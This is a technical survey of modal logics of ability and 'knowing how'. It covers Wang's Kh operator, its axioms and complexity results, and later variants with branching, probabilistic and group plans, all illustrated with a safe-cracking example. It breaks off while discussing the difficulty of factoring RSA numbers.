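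A probabilistic version of *de re* ability would require a single strategy whose probability of success meets the threshold in every state the agent can't distinguish from the actual one. If the robber types 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, he succeeds with probability p if the code is 0 and 1 − p if it is 1. The smaller of these probabilities is at most 1/2, and it equals 1/2 when he tosses a fair coin. He then knows he has an even chance whatever the code is, so he can open the safe *de re* at a threshold of 1/2 but no higher.

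The same method works for the safe with 10,000 codes that locks for good after n wrong attempts. If the robber chooses at random which n codes to try, his chance of opening the safe is n/10,000 whatever the right code is, even if some codes are more likely than others. With 9,999 attempts, he therefore passes a threshold of 99.9%, although he isn't able to open the safe *de re* in the strict sense.

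Agents often think some states are more likely than others, and could average over the states by likelihood instead of considering the worst case. If the robber is 90% sure that the code is 0, he estimates that always typing 0 has a 90% chance of success, although it will fail if the code is 1. Belardinelli and colleagues' models don't allow for this, because they assign probabilities to future events but not to the states an agent can't tell apart.

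Even a probability threshold of 1 is weaker than a guarantee. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) gives an example that we can adapt to the safe. Suppose wrong digits do no harm, but the banker secretly resets the code to 0 or 1 after each one. For any fixed series of digits, some series of codes defeats it, so no such plan guarantees success. If the robber instead chooses each digit by tossing a coin, his chance of failing n times in a row is 1/2^n, and he will eventually open the safe with probability 1. He could fail for ever, but this has probability 0. It would be strange to deny that he can open the safe.

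Probabilities can also make abilities harder to check, though not always. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that for agents with memoryless strategies that don't choose at random, model checking is Δ2P-complete, as it is without probabilities. For a single agent with perfect recall, Chatterjee and colleagues show that an algorithm can decide in exponential time whether some strategy reaches a goal with probability 1, just as it can decide whether some strategy guarantees the goal. But *Regular Games with Imperfect Information Are Not That Regular* (2024) points out that no algorithm can decide in every case whether some strategy meets a probability threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

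Guarantees are also easier to combine. If the robber has a plan that is certain to open each of ten safes, and opening one doesn't affect the others, he can be certain of opening all ten. If he has an independent 95% chance with each safe, he passes a 90% threshold for each, but his chance of opening all ten is only about 60%.

There is also no single threshold that would suit every decision. Suppose again that the robber values an open safe at 100, getting locked in at −1,000 and walking out at 0. If p is his chance of typing the right digit, trying is better than walking out when

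100p − 1,000(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p must be more than 10/11, or about 91%. If a wrong digit cost him only 10, he should try whenever his chance was more than 1/11, or about 9%.

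## What does the basic logic of knowing how say?

The logics described so far express *de re* ability by adding something to the language, such as names for actions, variables for strategies, or a way of evaluating formulas at sets of states. Wang (2015), in *A Logic of Knowing How*, instead treated "knows how to" as a single operator, Kh. We consider plans only when working out whether a Kh formula is true, since the formula itself doesn't name one.

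The underlying idea, as Liu and Wang (2025) put it in *Distributed Knowing How*, is that an agent knows how to achieve a goal if it has a plan made up of its own actions and knows that it can carry out the plan and that the plan will end with the goal achieved.

### Ability, luck and unspoken conditions

Philosophers disagree about whether knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1946 that it isn't, and Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that it is. People on Ryle's side often identify knowing how with an ability. Wang designs the operator with two problems for the ability view in mind, but doesn't try to settle the dispute.

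One problem is that people can know how to do things they can't do at the moment. Like Boylan's injured Rachmaninov, a chef who has run out of sugar may still know how to make a cake. The other problem is that people can do things they don't know how to do. Someone may win the lottery without knowing how to, because she couldn't have guaranteed that her ticket would win.

Wang's answer to the first problem is that claims about knowing how often come with unspoken conditions. In Wang (2016), in *A logic of goal-directed knowing how*, the example is a resident of Amsterdam who says he knows how to get to the airport. If you then tell him that a strike has stopped all public transport, he may say that in that case he doesn't know. His first answer assumed that the trains were running. Wang therefore gives the operator two places, one for the condition and one for the goal:

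Kh(ψ, φ) means that the agent knows how to achieve φ given ψ.

The chef knows how to make a cake given that she has the ingredients. To deal with the lottery, Wang requires a plan that succeeds from every situation where the condition is true.

### Plans that can't get stuck

A model in this logic is a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with one of the agent's actions. Wang calls it an *ability map* because it represents what the agent knows about its own actions and their effects. The condition ψ picks out the states in which the agent might be starting, so the model doesn't need the dashed lines that join states that look the same in the graph of the safe.

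A plan is a finite sequence of actions, fixed in advance. The idea comes from conformant planning, a branch of automated planning that looks for sequences that work in spite of uncertainty about the starting point. A plan is strongly executable at a state if the agent can always carry out the next action, whatever the earlier ones turn out to do. Then:

Kh(ψ, φ) is true if and only if there is a plan such that, at every state where ψ is true, the plan is strongly executable and φ is true wherever it can end.

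Wang illustrates this with the floor of a building. Five places, numbered 1 to 5, lie in a row, and the agent can step right from each except the last. It can also go up from 2 to 6, from 3 to 7 and from 4 to 8. Places 4, 7 and 8 are safe. The agent knows that it is at 2 or 3, but not which. Does it know how to reach safety?

| Plan | Starting from 2 | Starting from 3 | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
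| Up | Ends at 6, not safe | Ends at 7, safe | No |
| Right, right | Ends at 4, safe | Ends at 5, not safe | No |
| Right, right, up | Ends at 8, safe | Gets stuck at 5 | No |
| Right, up | Ends at 7, safe | Ends at 8, safe | Yes |

One qualifying plan is enough, so the agent knows how to reach safety given that it is at 2 or 3, even though it will not know its location at any point.

The plan "right, right, up" fails only because it can get stuck. Whenever the agent completes it, they end up at 8, which is safe. If we dropped strong executability and looked only at where plans end, this plan would count as a success. The plan "up, up" would too, even though the agent can't complete it from either starting place. Since it has no endings, every goal would be trivially true at all of them, and the agent would know how to achieve anything.

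A plan can also get stuck because an action has uncertain effects. Suppose that if the robber pulls the handle of the vault door, either the door opens or the handle comes off. "Pull the handle, walk in" is not strongly executable, because he can't walk in if the handle comes off. If he has a key that always opens the door, "use the key, walk in" is strongly executable, so he knows how to get in.

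### What is true everywhere

The language has no separate operator for ordinary knowledge, but Wang defines something close to one:

Uφ = Kh(¬φ, ⊥)

Read literally, Uφ means that the agent knows how to bring about a contradiction (⊥) given that φ is false. A strongly executable plan always ends somewhere, and a contradiction isn't true anywhere, so no plan can do this from any state. So Uφ is true exactly when there are no states where φ is false, meaning φ is true everywhere on the map.

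Wang reads U as background knowledge that the agent takes for granted while planning, such as the laws of physics, and not as knowledge of passing facts, such as which code the banker has set today. New background knowledge can create know-how. In one of Wang's examples, a doctor isn't sure that she can treat a patient safely, because the only medicine might have a very bad side effect. If research rules out the side effect, we delete the states where it occurs from the map, and the doctor knows how to treat the patient.

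Kh formulas also have the same truth value at every state, because their definition refers to all the states where the condition is true and not to the actual one. "The robber knows how to open the safe given that the code is 0" is true even when the code is 1. This suits the chef without sugar, but it doesn't tell us what an agent can choose to do now. For that, Wang suggests adding the operator K, so that an agent knows how to achieve φ in its present situation if there is some ψ for which both of these are true:

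Kψ and Kh(ψ, φ)

If the robber glimpses a 0, he knows that the code is 0, and he knows how to open the safe given that it is 0, so opening the safe is an available option. Without the glimpse, he knows only that the code is 0 or 1, so the option is available only if he knows how to open the safe given only that information.

### The axioms

Wang's system adds six axioms to ordinary propositional logic:

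| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| Kh(p, r) ∧ Kh(r, q) → Kh(p, q) | If the agent knows how to get from p to r and from r to q, it knows how to get from p to q. |
| U(p → q) → Kh(p, q) | If q is already true wherever p is, the agent knows how to achieve q given p. |
| Kh(p, q) → U Kh(p, q) | If the agent knows how, this is true everywhere on the map. |
| ¬Kh(p, q) → U ¬Kh(p, q) | If it doesn't know how, this is also true everywhere. |
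| Up ∧ U(p → q) → Uq | If p is true everywhere, and q is true wherever p is, then q is true everywhere. |
| Up → p | Whatever is true everywhere is true here. |

The sign ∧ means "and". Wang proved that these axioms and three standard rules of inference yield exactly the formulas true in every ability map.

The first axiom, composition, is true because the agent can follow one plan with another. Its plan for r always finishes at a state where r is true, and its plan for q works from every such state. But the first plan has to guarantee everything the second requires. Suppose the robber knows how to get from the hall into the vault, and knows how to open the safe given that he is in the vault and the code is 0. It doesn't follow that he knows how to get from the hall to an open safe, because his first plan doesn't guarantee that the code is 0.

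The second axiom relies on the empty plan, in which the agent does nothing. If the safe is already open, the robber knows how to achieve an open safe by leaving it alone. Wang admits that philosophers may not like this, since we wouldn't say that people know how to digest food just because it happens without their doing anything. A stronger operator avoids the problem by requiring that the condition does not already ensure the goal:

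Kh⁺(ψ, φ) = Kh(ψ, φ) ∧ ¬U(ψ → φ)

For someone counting an agent's options, the stronger operator seems better, because it leaves out results that the agent would get anyway.

The next two axioms follow from the fact that Kh formulas have the same truth value everywhere. If we read U as background knowledge, they mean that agents always know what they know how to do and what they don't. Wang notes that this is debatable.

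Several other principles follow from the axioms. If an agent knows how to achieve a goal, it also knows how to achieve any weaker goal, or the same goal under a stronger condition. For example, a doctor who knows that a disease is of a certain type, and knows how to cure that type, knows how to cure the disease. Wang also derives a counterpart of Moore's rule for longer plans:

Kh(r, Kh(p, q) ∧ p) → Kh(r, q)

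If an agent knows how to reach a state where p is true and where it knows how to get from p to q, then it already knows how to reach q. This is weaker than it looks, because in the basic logic Kh(p, q) can't be false before an action and true after it, so an agent never gains know-how by acting. In Moore's theory, by contrast, the robber learns which digit to type only by reading the note.

### Two inferences that fail

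Suppose the robber is in the vault, where no arrow leads out of *open* or *jailed*. Write c0 for "the code is 0" and c1 for "the code is 1", and let each be true only in the vault state with that code, before he types anything. Then:

| Formula | True? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kh(c0, open) | Yes | "Type 0" always works |
| Kh(c1, open) | Yes | "Type 1" always works |
| Kh(c0 ∨ c1, open) | No | No single plan works for both codes |

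Typing either digit locks him in if the code is the other one, doing nothing leaves the safe shut, and any longer plan gets stuck after one step. So knowing how to achieve a goal given each of two conditions doesn't imply knowing how to achieve it given only that one or the other is true. In Wang's version, a doctor has two medicines for one symptom. Each medicine cures the patient if the symptom has one of its two possible causes and kills him if it has the other. The doctor could cure the patient if someone told her the cause, but she doesn't know how to cure him given only the symptom.

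The formula Kh(c0 ∨ c1, open) is false for the same reason that the robber lacks a winning strategy *de re*. Kh(start, open) is false too, so he doesn't appear to gain an ability by waiting.

The conclusion may still be true, for example if the robber can safely type both digits in turn and the safe stays open. The inference fails in general because the two plans may have nothing in common, and the first mistake may be irreversible.

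The other inference that fails combines goals:

Kh(p, q) ∧ Kh(p, r) → Kh(p, q ∧ r)

Wang's counterexample is that you can know how to open a door and how to close it without knowing how to have it open and closed at the same time. The same can happen with goals that don't contradict each other. Suppose the robber has time to carry out either the cash or the jewels before the guard returns, but not both. He knows how to get the cash and how to get the jewels, but not how to get both. Ordinary knowledge is different, since anyone who knows p and knows q also knows "p and q" under the standard definition. So when an agent knows how to achieve each goal on a list, we can't assume that it could achieve them all together.

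### Can an agent like this exist?

Suppose a designer wants a robot that knows how to get from the dock to the store and from the store to the laboratory, but doesn't know how to get from the dock to the laboratory. Composition rules out such a robot. A conflict in a long list of requirements may be much harder to spot. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a formula is true in at least one model, so the designer can use a program that solves it to check whether the list is consistent.

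Wang proved in 2016 that the satisfiability problem is decidable, because any satisfiable formula with n sentence letters is true in some model with at most 2^n states. *How Easy it is to Know How* (Areces, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) placed the problem in the class Σ2P. A program can verify "yes" answers to problems in this class in polynomial time if it gets instant answers to NP questions. *Satisfiability for Knowing How over Linear Plans is NP-complete* (Areces, Barceló and colleagues, May 2026) then proved that the problem is NP-complete.

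Their proof translates claims about knowing how into claims about what is true everywhere and what is true somewhere. These belong to S5, a standard logic whose satisfiability problem is known to be NP-complete. The translation has three parts:

- "The agent knows how to achieve χ given ψ" becomes "ψ is true nowhere, or χ is true somewhere". If this is so, we can invent an action that leads from every ψ-state to every χ-state.
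- "The agent doesn't know how to achieve χ given ψ" becomes "somewhere, ψ is true and χ is false". Otherwise, the empty plan would achieve χ.
- A further condition prevents the invented actions from combining into a plan that the agent is supposed to lack, as they would for the robot in the dock.

For the third part, the program guesses which plans can be chained, meaning that the goal of one always satisfies the condition of the next. It then checks that no chain provides a forbidden plan. For each chain and forbidden plan, this requires either a state that meets the forbidden plan's condition but not the chain's, or a state that meets the chain's goal but not the forbidden plan's.

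We can use the translation to check that the inference about the safe fails. Kh(c0, open) and Kh(c1, open) require only that the safe is open in some state. ¬Kh(c0 ∨ c1, open) requires a state with one of the codes where the safe is shut. It also requires a state where c1 is true and c0 is false, so that "type 0" doesn't work for both codes, and a state where c0 is true and c1 is false, so that "type 1" doesn't either. Three states are enough: one for each code, with the safe shut, and one where the safe is open and neither c0 nor c1 is true. The invented actions can't be chained, because the open state satisfies neither starting condition. All three formulas can therefore be true together.

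Areces and colleagues also show that every satisfiable formula has a fairly small model, whose number of states grows at most with the cube of the formula's length. The proof ends up not involving plans or strong executability, because we can choose the map and give the agent a one-step action for everything it is supposed to know how to do.

### Does this agent have a plan?

When we ask about a particular agent, the map is fixed, and we have to find out whether it contains a suitable plan. Demri and Fervari (2023) proved in *Model-Checking for Ability-Based Logics with Constrained Plans* that this problem is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore at least as hard as satisfiability, and most computer scientists expect it to be harder. Areces and colleagues call this ordering very uncommon.

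A single plan has to work from every possible starting point. On Wang's floor, the possible positions are 2 and 3 at the start, 3 and 4 after a step to the right, and 7 and 8 after going up. A program can track this whole set of positions at each step. The shortest successful plan never produces the same set twice, since the agent could skip the steps in between. On a map with n states, it therefore has fewer than 2^n steps, a limit of about a trillion for 40 states. Demri and Fervari give a looser limit, which is also exponential. A polynomial amount of memory is still enough, because the program can search for a plan while storing only the current set and the number of steps, rather than the whole plan.

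Demri and Fervari use finite automata, simple machines that read a sequence of symbols and accept or reject it, to show that the problem can be as hard as any in PSPACE. Deciding whether all the machines in a given collection accept some common sequence is known to be PSPACE-complete. Demri and Fervari put the diagrams of all the machines side by side on one map and treat each symbol as an action. An agent that doesn't know which machine it is in knows how to reach an accepting state exactly when there is one sequence that every machine accepts.

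Model checking can show what an actual agent knows how to do. A satisfiability test can't, though it can find contradictions in a specification. If an agent has a short plan, one can prove it by presenting the plan and following the possible positions step by step. Proving that the agent has no plan may require ruling out a vast number of possible plans.

### Fixed plans and complete maps

The plans in this logic can't branch on what the agent observes, so it leaves out options that depend on getting information first. For example, if a wrong digit locks the robber in, Kh is false even when he can read the banker's note first. Under Moore's theory and the one by Lespérance and colleagues, he can open the safe.

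Wang called branching plans an important next step, but suspected they might not change which formulas are true in every model. This is plausible for the inference about the safe. Branching plans would help a robber with a note, but some maps would still have no note, and one such map is enough to refute the inference.

The logic can also overstate what agents know how to do, because it defines their know-how by the map alone. If the map contains a successful plan, the agent counts as knowing how, even if the plan has billions of steps and the agent would never find it. Wang calls this a new kind of logical omniscience.

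Wang points out that agents may have abilities they don't realise they have, so the map should include only the abilities they are aware of. Suppose an engineer instead draws the map from the plans of the vault and includes the hidden release lever that opens the safe whatever the code. Kh(c0 ∨ c1, open) is then true, although the robber has never heard of the lever. Here the formula means only that some fixed sequence of actions would open the safe under either code. This is stronger than reachability, which would allow a different sequence for each code, but it doesn't make the open safe an available option for the robber.

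## How do the later logics of knowing how differ?

In Wang's basic logic, an agent knows how to reach a goal if some fixed sequence of actions is certain to reach it from every situation that meets a stated condition. By this standard, a robber may not know how to open the safe even if he could read a note first, but a robber counts as knowing how even if he has never heard of the hidden lever. Later logics change what counts as a plan, whose ignorance matters, how certain success has to be, or whether agents can act together.

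### Plans that depend on what the agent learns

A doctor wants to cure a patient's pain but doesn't know whether the patient has a certain allergy. If there is no allergy, pills will cure the pain and surgery is not an option. If there is one, surgery will cure the pain, while pills may or may not. No fixed sequence of treatments is certain to work, but the doctor can test for the allergy and then choose.

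*Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari, Herzig and colleagues, 2017) uses this case to introduce a logic in which plans can branch. The logic's language contains both K and a one-place Kh, so Kh φ means that the agent knows how to achieve φ from its present situation.

A strategy in this logic assigns actions to *information sets*, which are sets of states that look the same to the agent. The agent must be able to perform the assigned action in every state in the set. A strategy can leave some information sets out, and the agent stops when it reaches one of these. Kh φ is true if there is a strategy such that, from the agent's present information set:

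- the agent always stops after finitely many steps;
- wherever it stops, φ is true in every state it then considers possible.

The plan "test for an allergy, then give pills if there isn't one and operate if there is" meets both conditions, so the doctor knows how to cure the pain. Without the test, the doctor would know that some treatment works but not which one.

Five axioms describe how Kh behaves and how it relates to K:

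| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| K p → Kh p | If the agent knows that p is true, it knows how to achieve p, by doing nothing. |
| Kh p → Kh K p | If it knows how to achieve p, it knows how to reach a situation where it knows that p is true. |
| Kh p → K Kh p | If it knows how to achieve p, it knows that it knows how. |
| Kh Kh p → Kh p | If it knows how to reach a situation where it knows how to achieve p, it already knows how to achieve p. |
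| Kh ⊥ → ⊥ | It never knows how to achieve a contradiction. |

Kh p implies Kh K p because an agent may stop only where p is true in every state it considers possible, so when it stops it knows that p is true. Fervari and colleagues think this is reasonable for agents that never forget, but it is less convincing for others. A sober person may know how to get drunk without knowing how to reach a state where he knows he is drunk, if drunk people don't realise that they are.

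Kh p implies K Kh p because a strategy assigns actions to whole information sets, so whatever works in one state works in every state that looks the same. The converse holds because whatever an agent knows is true, so Kh p and K Kh p are equivalent. It follows that an agent also knows when it lacks know-how. If Kh p is false, so is K Kh p. Under the standard definition of knowledge, the agent then knows that K Kh p is false, and therefore that Kh p is false.

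The axiom Kh Kh p → Kh p applies to the robber with the note. He will know how to open the safe once he has read the note, so by the axiom he already knows how. The axiom is harder to prove than it looks, because strategies that work separately can conflict when combined. Suppose a plan takes the agent to room A or room B, and the agent knows a way out from each. The route from A leads through B, and the route from B leads through A. If the agent followed the route from A whenever it was in A and the route from B whenever it was in B, it would walk back and forth for ever. The proof avoids this by ordering the strategies and using each one only where no earlier one specifies an action. If the route from A comes first, the agent also follows it in B and gets out.

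Fervari and colleagues restrict this axiom to know-how about reaching goals. Someone may know how to learn to swim, by taking a good course, without yet knowing how to swim.

The definition is stricter than some earlier accounts because it follows the agent from one information set to the next, rather than from state to state. It excludes "go left, then type 0", the uniform strategy that always works for the robber with two lookalike rooms. Once he is inside, his information set contains both rooms, and typing 0 would fail in the right-hand one. In this logic, he therefore doesn't know how to open the safe.

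The same feature excludes an agent that tries to cut down a tree without knowing how many chops it will take. However many chops it has made, the agent still considers it possible that the tree needs several more. The sequence of information sets in which the tree is standing can therefore go on for ever, although every actual tree eventually falls. The strategy fails the condition that the agent always stops, so the agent doesn't know how to cut down the tree. But the agent is able to cut it down under the definition given by Lespérance and colleagues. The two accounts agree if the agent knows an upper limit on the number of chops and can count them.

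### Plans that may stop early

In the basic logic, a plan fails if it can ever get stuck, even if the agent has already reached its goal. Suppose that wrong digits do no harm and that the keypad switches off when the safe opens. "Type 0, type 1" then opens the safe under either code. But if the code is 0, the robber can't carry out the second step, because the keypad is off. The opposite order gets stuck if the code is 1. So Kh(c0 ∨ c1, open) is false, where c0 and c1 stand for the two codes, as before.

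*Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* describes a weaker operator, Kh^w, which allows a plan to stop early as long as the goal is true wherever it stops. Kh^w(c0 ∨ c1, open) is true, which seems to better describe what the robber can choose to do. Another operator, with three places, adds a condition on the intermediate steps. Kh(in the vault, the alarm is silent, open) means that the robber knows how to open the safe, starting in the vault, without setting off the alarm on the way.

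### Agents that cannot tell plans apart

A baker may have everything she needs for a cake and still not know how to bake it, because she doesn't realise that it matters how she mixes the ingredients. Areces, Fervari and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Semantics for Multi-Agent Knowing How Logics*, represent this by adding ignorance about plans to the basic logic. Each agent has a set of plans that it takes into account, and this set is divided into groups of plans that the agent can't tell apart. Then, for an agent i:

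Kh_i(ψ, φ) is true if and only if i has a group of plans such that, from every state where ψ is true, every plan in the group is strongly executable and always ends where φ is true.

Being unable to tell two plans apart means not realising that they can have different results. The baker may know that folding and whipping are different actions without realising that their results can differ. She may also think that the order of two steps makes no difference, or that opening the oven five times is the same as opening it once.

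Suppose two bakers, Ada and Ben, share a kitchen. Adding flour and then milk gives a smooth batter, while adding milk and then flour gives a lumpy one. Ada knows that the order matters, and Ben doesn't.

| Baker | Groups of plans | Does every plan in some group give a smooth batter? |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | {flour, milk} and {milk, flour}, as separate groups | Yes |
| Ben | Both orders in one group | No |

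Both bakers have the same ingredients and can perform the same actions, but only Ada knows how to make a smooth batter. Ben could make one by luck. If he learns that the order matters, his group splits in two and he gains the know-how, although nothing in the kitchen has changed. Areces and colleagues suggest modelling "learning how" in this way.

The logic can also describe an agent that is unaware of a plan, which the standard model can't. An engineer who knows about the hidden release lever has "pull the lever" among her plans, but the robber doesn't. Kh_engineer(c0 ∨ c1, open) is therefore true and Kh_robber(c0 ∨ c1, open) is false, although both could pull the lever.

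Two axioms of the basic logic fail here. An agent no longer automatically knows how to achieve what is already true, because it may not have considered doing nothing, or may be unable to tell this from a plan that has a different result. Composition also fails. In a model given by Areces and colleagues, an agent can get from p to q by action *a*, and from q to r by action *b*, but it can't tell "*a*, then *b*" from another action, *c*, which doesn't lead to r. So it knows how to get from p to q and from q to r, but not from p to r. If every agent considered every plan and could tell all plans apart, the logic would be the same as the basic one.

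The logic still idealises agents. An agent that knows how to achieve a goal also counts as knowing how to achieve anything that is true wherever the goal is true in the model, even if it hasn't noticed the connection. The logic also has no dashed lines between states, so it can't represent what agents know about their present situation. And whoever builds the model has to decide which plans an agent confuses, since the logic doesn't explain why Ben thinks the order doesn't matter.

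The model lists the plans, so a program no longer has to search for them. Model checking therefore takes only polynomial time, whereas it is PSPACE-complete in the basic logic.

### Plans that only probably work

All these logics require a plan that is certain to succeed. Castro, D'Argenio and Fervari (2025), in *How Lucky Are You to Know Your Way?*, drop this requirement. Their operator has a probability q, which must be greater than 0:

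Kh_q(ψ, φ) is true if and only if there is a plan that achieves φ with probability at least q from every state where ψ is true.

A plan no longer has to be strongly executable. If it gets stuck, that attempt simply counts as a failure.

In their example, someone in a burning building has to get out and raise the alarm. A ramp leads, with equal probability, either to a panic button or to a place where she can only phone for help. The button always works, but the phone call fails one time in ten.

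| Plan | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Take the ramp, press the button | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Take the ramp, make the call | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Take the ramp, then do whichever is possible | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 |

None of these plans is certain to work, so under the basic logic she doesn't know how to get out and raise the alarm. It is more informative to say that she knows how to do so with probability 0.95.

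Only the plan in the bottom row responds to where she ends up. Castro and colleagues allow for such plans by combining probabilities with groups of plans that the agent can't tell apart. Suppose she can't tell the two fixed plans apart. If she must commit to one at the start, she might pick the worse one, so we can credit her only with 0.45. If she can switch between them on the way, she reaches 0.95.

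Switching can also lower the probability of success that we can count on. Suppose an agent's first step leads to one of two equally likely states. In one, action *b* succeeds with probability 0.9 and action *c* with probability 0.1, and in the other these probabilities are reversed. Committing to either action gives a 0.5 probability of success. An agent that switches without understanding the difference might choose the worse action in both states, which lowers the probability to 0.1.

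The definition also uses the worst case for anything a plan leaves open. The building has two lifts, one that fails a fifth of the time and one that always fails. The plan "take the lift, make the call" doesn't specify which lift to take, so its guaranteed probability of success is 0.

Adding probabilities makes no difference when an agent's only uncertainty is about its starting point. Castro and colleagues prove that in models where no action has a random result, Kh_q is true exactly when Kh is. In the vault, where a wrong digit locks the robber in, Kh_q(c0 ∨ c1, open) is false for every q, because each digit is certain to fail under one of the codes. To give the robber an even chance, we would have to add a random action, such as "toss a coin and type the digit it selects", which would make Kh_0.5(c0 ∨ c1, open) true.

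Composition also weakens. If an agent knows how to get from the hall to the vault with probability 0.9, and from there to an open safe with probability 0.9, it follows only that the agent knows how to get from the hall to an open safe with probability 0.81. When the agent must commit to a fixed plan, no algorithm can decide in every case whether Kh_q is true. If the agent can switch between plans on the way, an algorithm can decide this in polynomial time, provided that finite automata describe the groups of plans.

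### Groups that pool what they know

A group may know how to do things that none of its members know how to do alone. Jamroga and Ågotnes point out that a gang of robbers can pool their information and pick the best joint strategy if they can talk to each other, but otherwise they need something like common knowledge of which strategy will work.

Pooling also helps the two gambling robots in Jamroga and Ågotnes's card game when both want robot A to win. Robot A can keep or exchange its card, and robot B can leave the rules unchanged or make the queen beat the ace.

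| Robot A's card | Robot B's card | Joint moves that make robot A win |
|---|---|---|
| Ace | King | A keeps |
| Ace | Queen | A exchanges, or A keeps and B leaves the rules alone |
| King | Ace | A exchanges and B changes the rules |
| King | Queen | A keeps, or A exchanges and B leaves the rules alone |
| Queen | Ace | A keeps and B changes the rules |
| Queen | King | A exchanges |

Robot A never knows how to guarantee a win by itself, because it can't see robot B's card and doesn't control the rules. Robot B knows how only when it holds the queen, which loses to every other card unless the rules change. In the other four deals, neither robot knows how alone. If they pool their information by showing each other their cards, they can always pick a winning joint move.

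Agreeing on a strategy in advance is not quite as good. When robot A holds the queen, it has to keep it if robot B holds the ace and exchange it if robot B holds the king. Robot A can't see which card robot B holds, so any pair of rules the robots agree on before the deal fails in at least one of the six cases. The best pair wins in the other five.

The logicians Naumov and Tao developed a logic for cases like this. As Liu and Wang describe it, a group knows how to achieve φ if it has a joint action, taking one step, and the group's pooled information guarantees that this action will achieve φ whatever everyone else does. Its key axiom applies to any two groups G and H with no members in common:

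Kh_G(φ → ψ) → (Kh_H φ → Kh_{G∪H} ψ)

G∪H is the group formed by combining G and H. For example, one robber knows how to rewire the lock so that it opens if the power is off, and another knows how to cut the power. Together, they know how to open the safe by acting at the same moment.

Liu and Wang's own logic allows groups to use strategies with several steps. It covers three ways in which a group can do more than its members:

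- Some actions need several people. Nobody can get a heavy couch round a corner alone, but two people can do it together.
- Members can take turns. One mathematician knows how to prove a lemma, another knows how to prove a theorem from it, and together they know how to prove the theorem.
- Members can act side by side. One doctor's treatment cures one illness and another doctor's cures a second, so if the treatments don't interfere, the doctors know how to cure both.

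When members act in parallel, the possible results are those that every member's action allows. One treatment guarantees only that the first illness is gone, and the other guarantees only that the second is gone, so the only result both allow is a patient with neither illness.

The doctors may need to pool their information as well as their actions. Suppose the patient has both illnesses, but each doctor is sure only of the one she treats, and the right treatment for it depends on whether the patient also has the other. Then neither doctor knows how to cure even the illness she treats. If they share what they know, they learn that the patient has both illnesses, and each can choose the right treatment.

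Naumov and Tao's key axiom fails in this logic. One member of a group may know how to reach her goal in one step, while another needs three steps to reach his, and by then her goal may no longer hold. Two actions may also be impossible to perform together, such as opening and closing a door. However, adding members to a group never takes away know-how, because the larger group can do everything the smaller one could.

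The operator describes what a group would know how to do after pooling its information. If the doctors can't talk to each other, curing the patient is not yet an option they can choose.

### What a group cannot do

Shanxia Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, adds an operator for inability to Coalition Logic, a language that describes what groups can ensure in a single step. ⟨C⟩φ means that group C has a joint action that ensures φ whatever everyone else does, and the operator is its negation:

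Iab_C φ ↔ ¬⟨C⟩φ

The operator adds no expressive power, but it makes the laws of inability easier to see. If a group is unable to ensure a goal, so is every smaller group within it. The group is also unable to ensure any stronger goal. Two groups that are each unable to ensure a goal may be able to ensure it together, as when two guards each hold one of the two keys needed to open a door.

One group's inability to ensure φ also doesn't give everyone else the ability to prevent φ. Suppose the banker sets the code to one of two digits at the same moment as the robber types one. The robber can't ensure that the safe opens, because for each digit there is a code that defeats it. The banker can't ensure that it stays shut either, because no single code defeats both digits.

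*A Logic of Inability* leaves imperfect information to later work, so its operator can't express the robber's original problem. If the banker has already set the code to 0, "type 0" ensures that the safe opens, so Iab_r open is false even though the robber doesn't know how to open the safe. The difference matters when someone relies on another agent's inability, as with the containment mechanisms the paper mentions. If a prisoner can't get out only because he doesn't know the code, he can escape once he learns it.

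### The logics side by side

| Logic | Kind of plan | Whose information counts | Must success be certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's basic logic | Fixed sequence of actions | The agent's, but only as the stated condition describes it | Yes |
| Fervari and colleagues | Branching strategy | The agent's, about its present situation | Yes |
| Areces and colleagues | Group of fixed sequences that the agent can't tell apart | The agent's, about plans | Yes |
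| Castro and colleagues, basic version | Fixed sequence of actions | The agent's, but only as the stated condition describes it | No, a probability of at least q is enough |
| Castro and colleagues, with switching | Any mixture of the plans in one group | The agent's, about plans | No, a probability of at least q is enough |
| Naumov and Tao | One joint action | The group's, pooled | Yes |
| Liu and Wang | Branching strategy that can include joint actions | The group's, pooled | Yes |
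| *A Logic of Inability* | One joint action | Nobody's | Yes, and a group without a certain way to succeed counts as unable |

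## What if the agent has the facts but cannot work out the plan?

In most of the logics described so far, agents are logically omniscient, which means that, like the robber with the banker's note about 8,051, they know everything that follows from what they know. This also affects claims about ability, because such an agent always finds a plan if its information is enough to determine one.

### The factoring safe

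Suppose the door of a safe shows a 617-digit number, N, which is the product of two large primes, p and q. The safe opens when someone types both primes. The robber can see N, knows how the safe works, and may try as often as he likes.

If N were 8,051, he could divide it by each prime in turn and find the factor 83 on the 23rd attempt. When N has 617 digits, he might have to try more than 10^300 primes. But if someone showed him p and q, he could check them with one multiplication.

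N has the same factors in every possible situation, so none of the states he considers possible has a different code. The standard accounts therefore count the open safe as an option for him:

- There is a particular action, typing p and then q, that he knows would open the safe.
- "Type p, then q" is a uniform strategy that works in every state he considers possible, so he has a winning strategy *de re*.
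- In Wang's basic logic, the same plan is strongly executable and always succeeds, so he knows how to open the safe.
- In Moore's theory, "type the prime factors of N" refers to the same action in every possible situation, so he knows which action it is.

Requiring only a probability of success makes no difference, because the plan succeeds with probability 1. The logic of Areces and colleagues can give a better answer, but only if whoever builds the model decides in advance that the robber can't tell the plan "type p, then q" from plans to type other pairs of numbers.

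How large N must be to defeat him depends on the date and on his equipment. The usual test cases are the RSA numbers, published as challenges and named after an encryption system that relies on factoring being hard. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, reports that Eric Lu factored one with 862 bits, or binary digits, in early September 2026. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the factors of an 896-bit number, which Weis found on 19 September with the AI model Claude. The tracking website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) puts the work for 896 bits at about 30 years on one GPU, the kind of processor used for AI. Its estimates for larger numbers imply roughly these times:

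| Size of N | One GPU | 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 30 years | 11 days |
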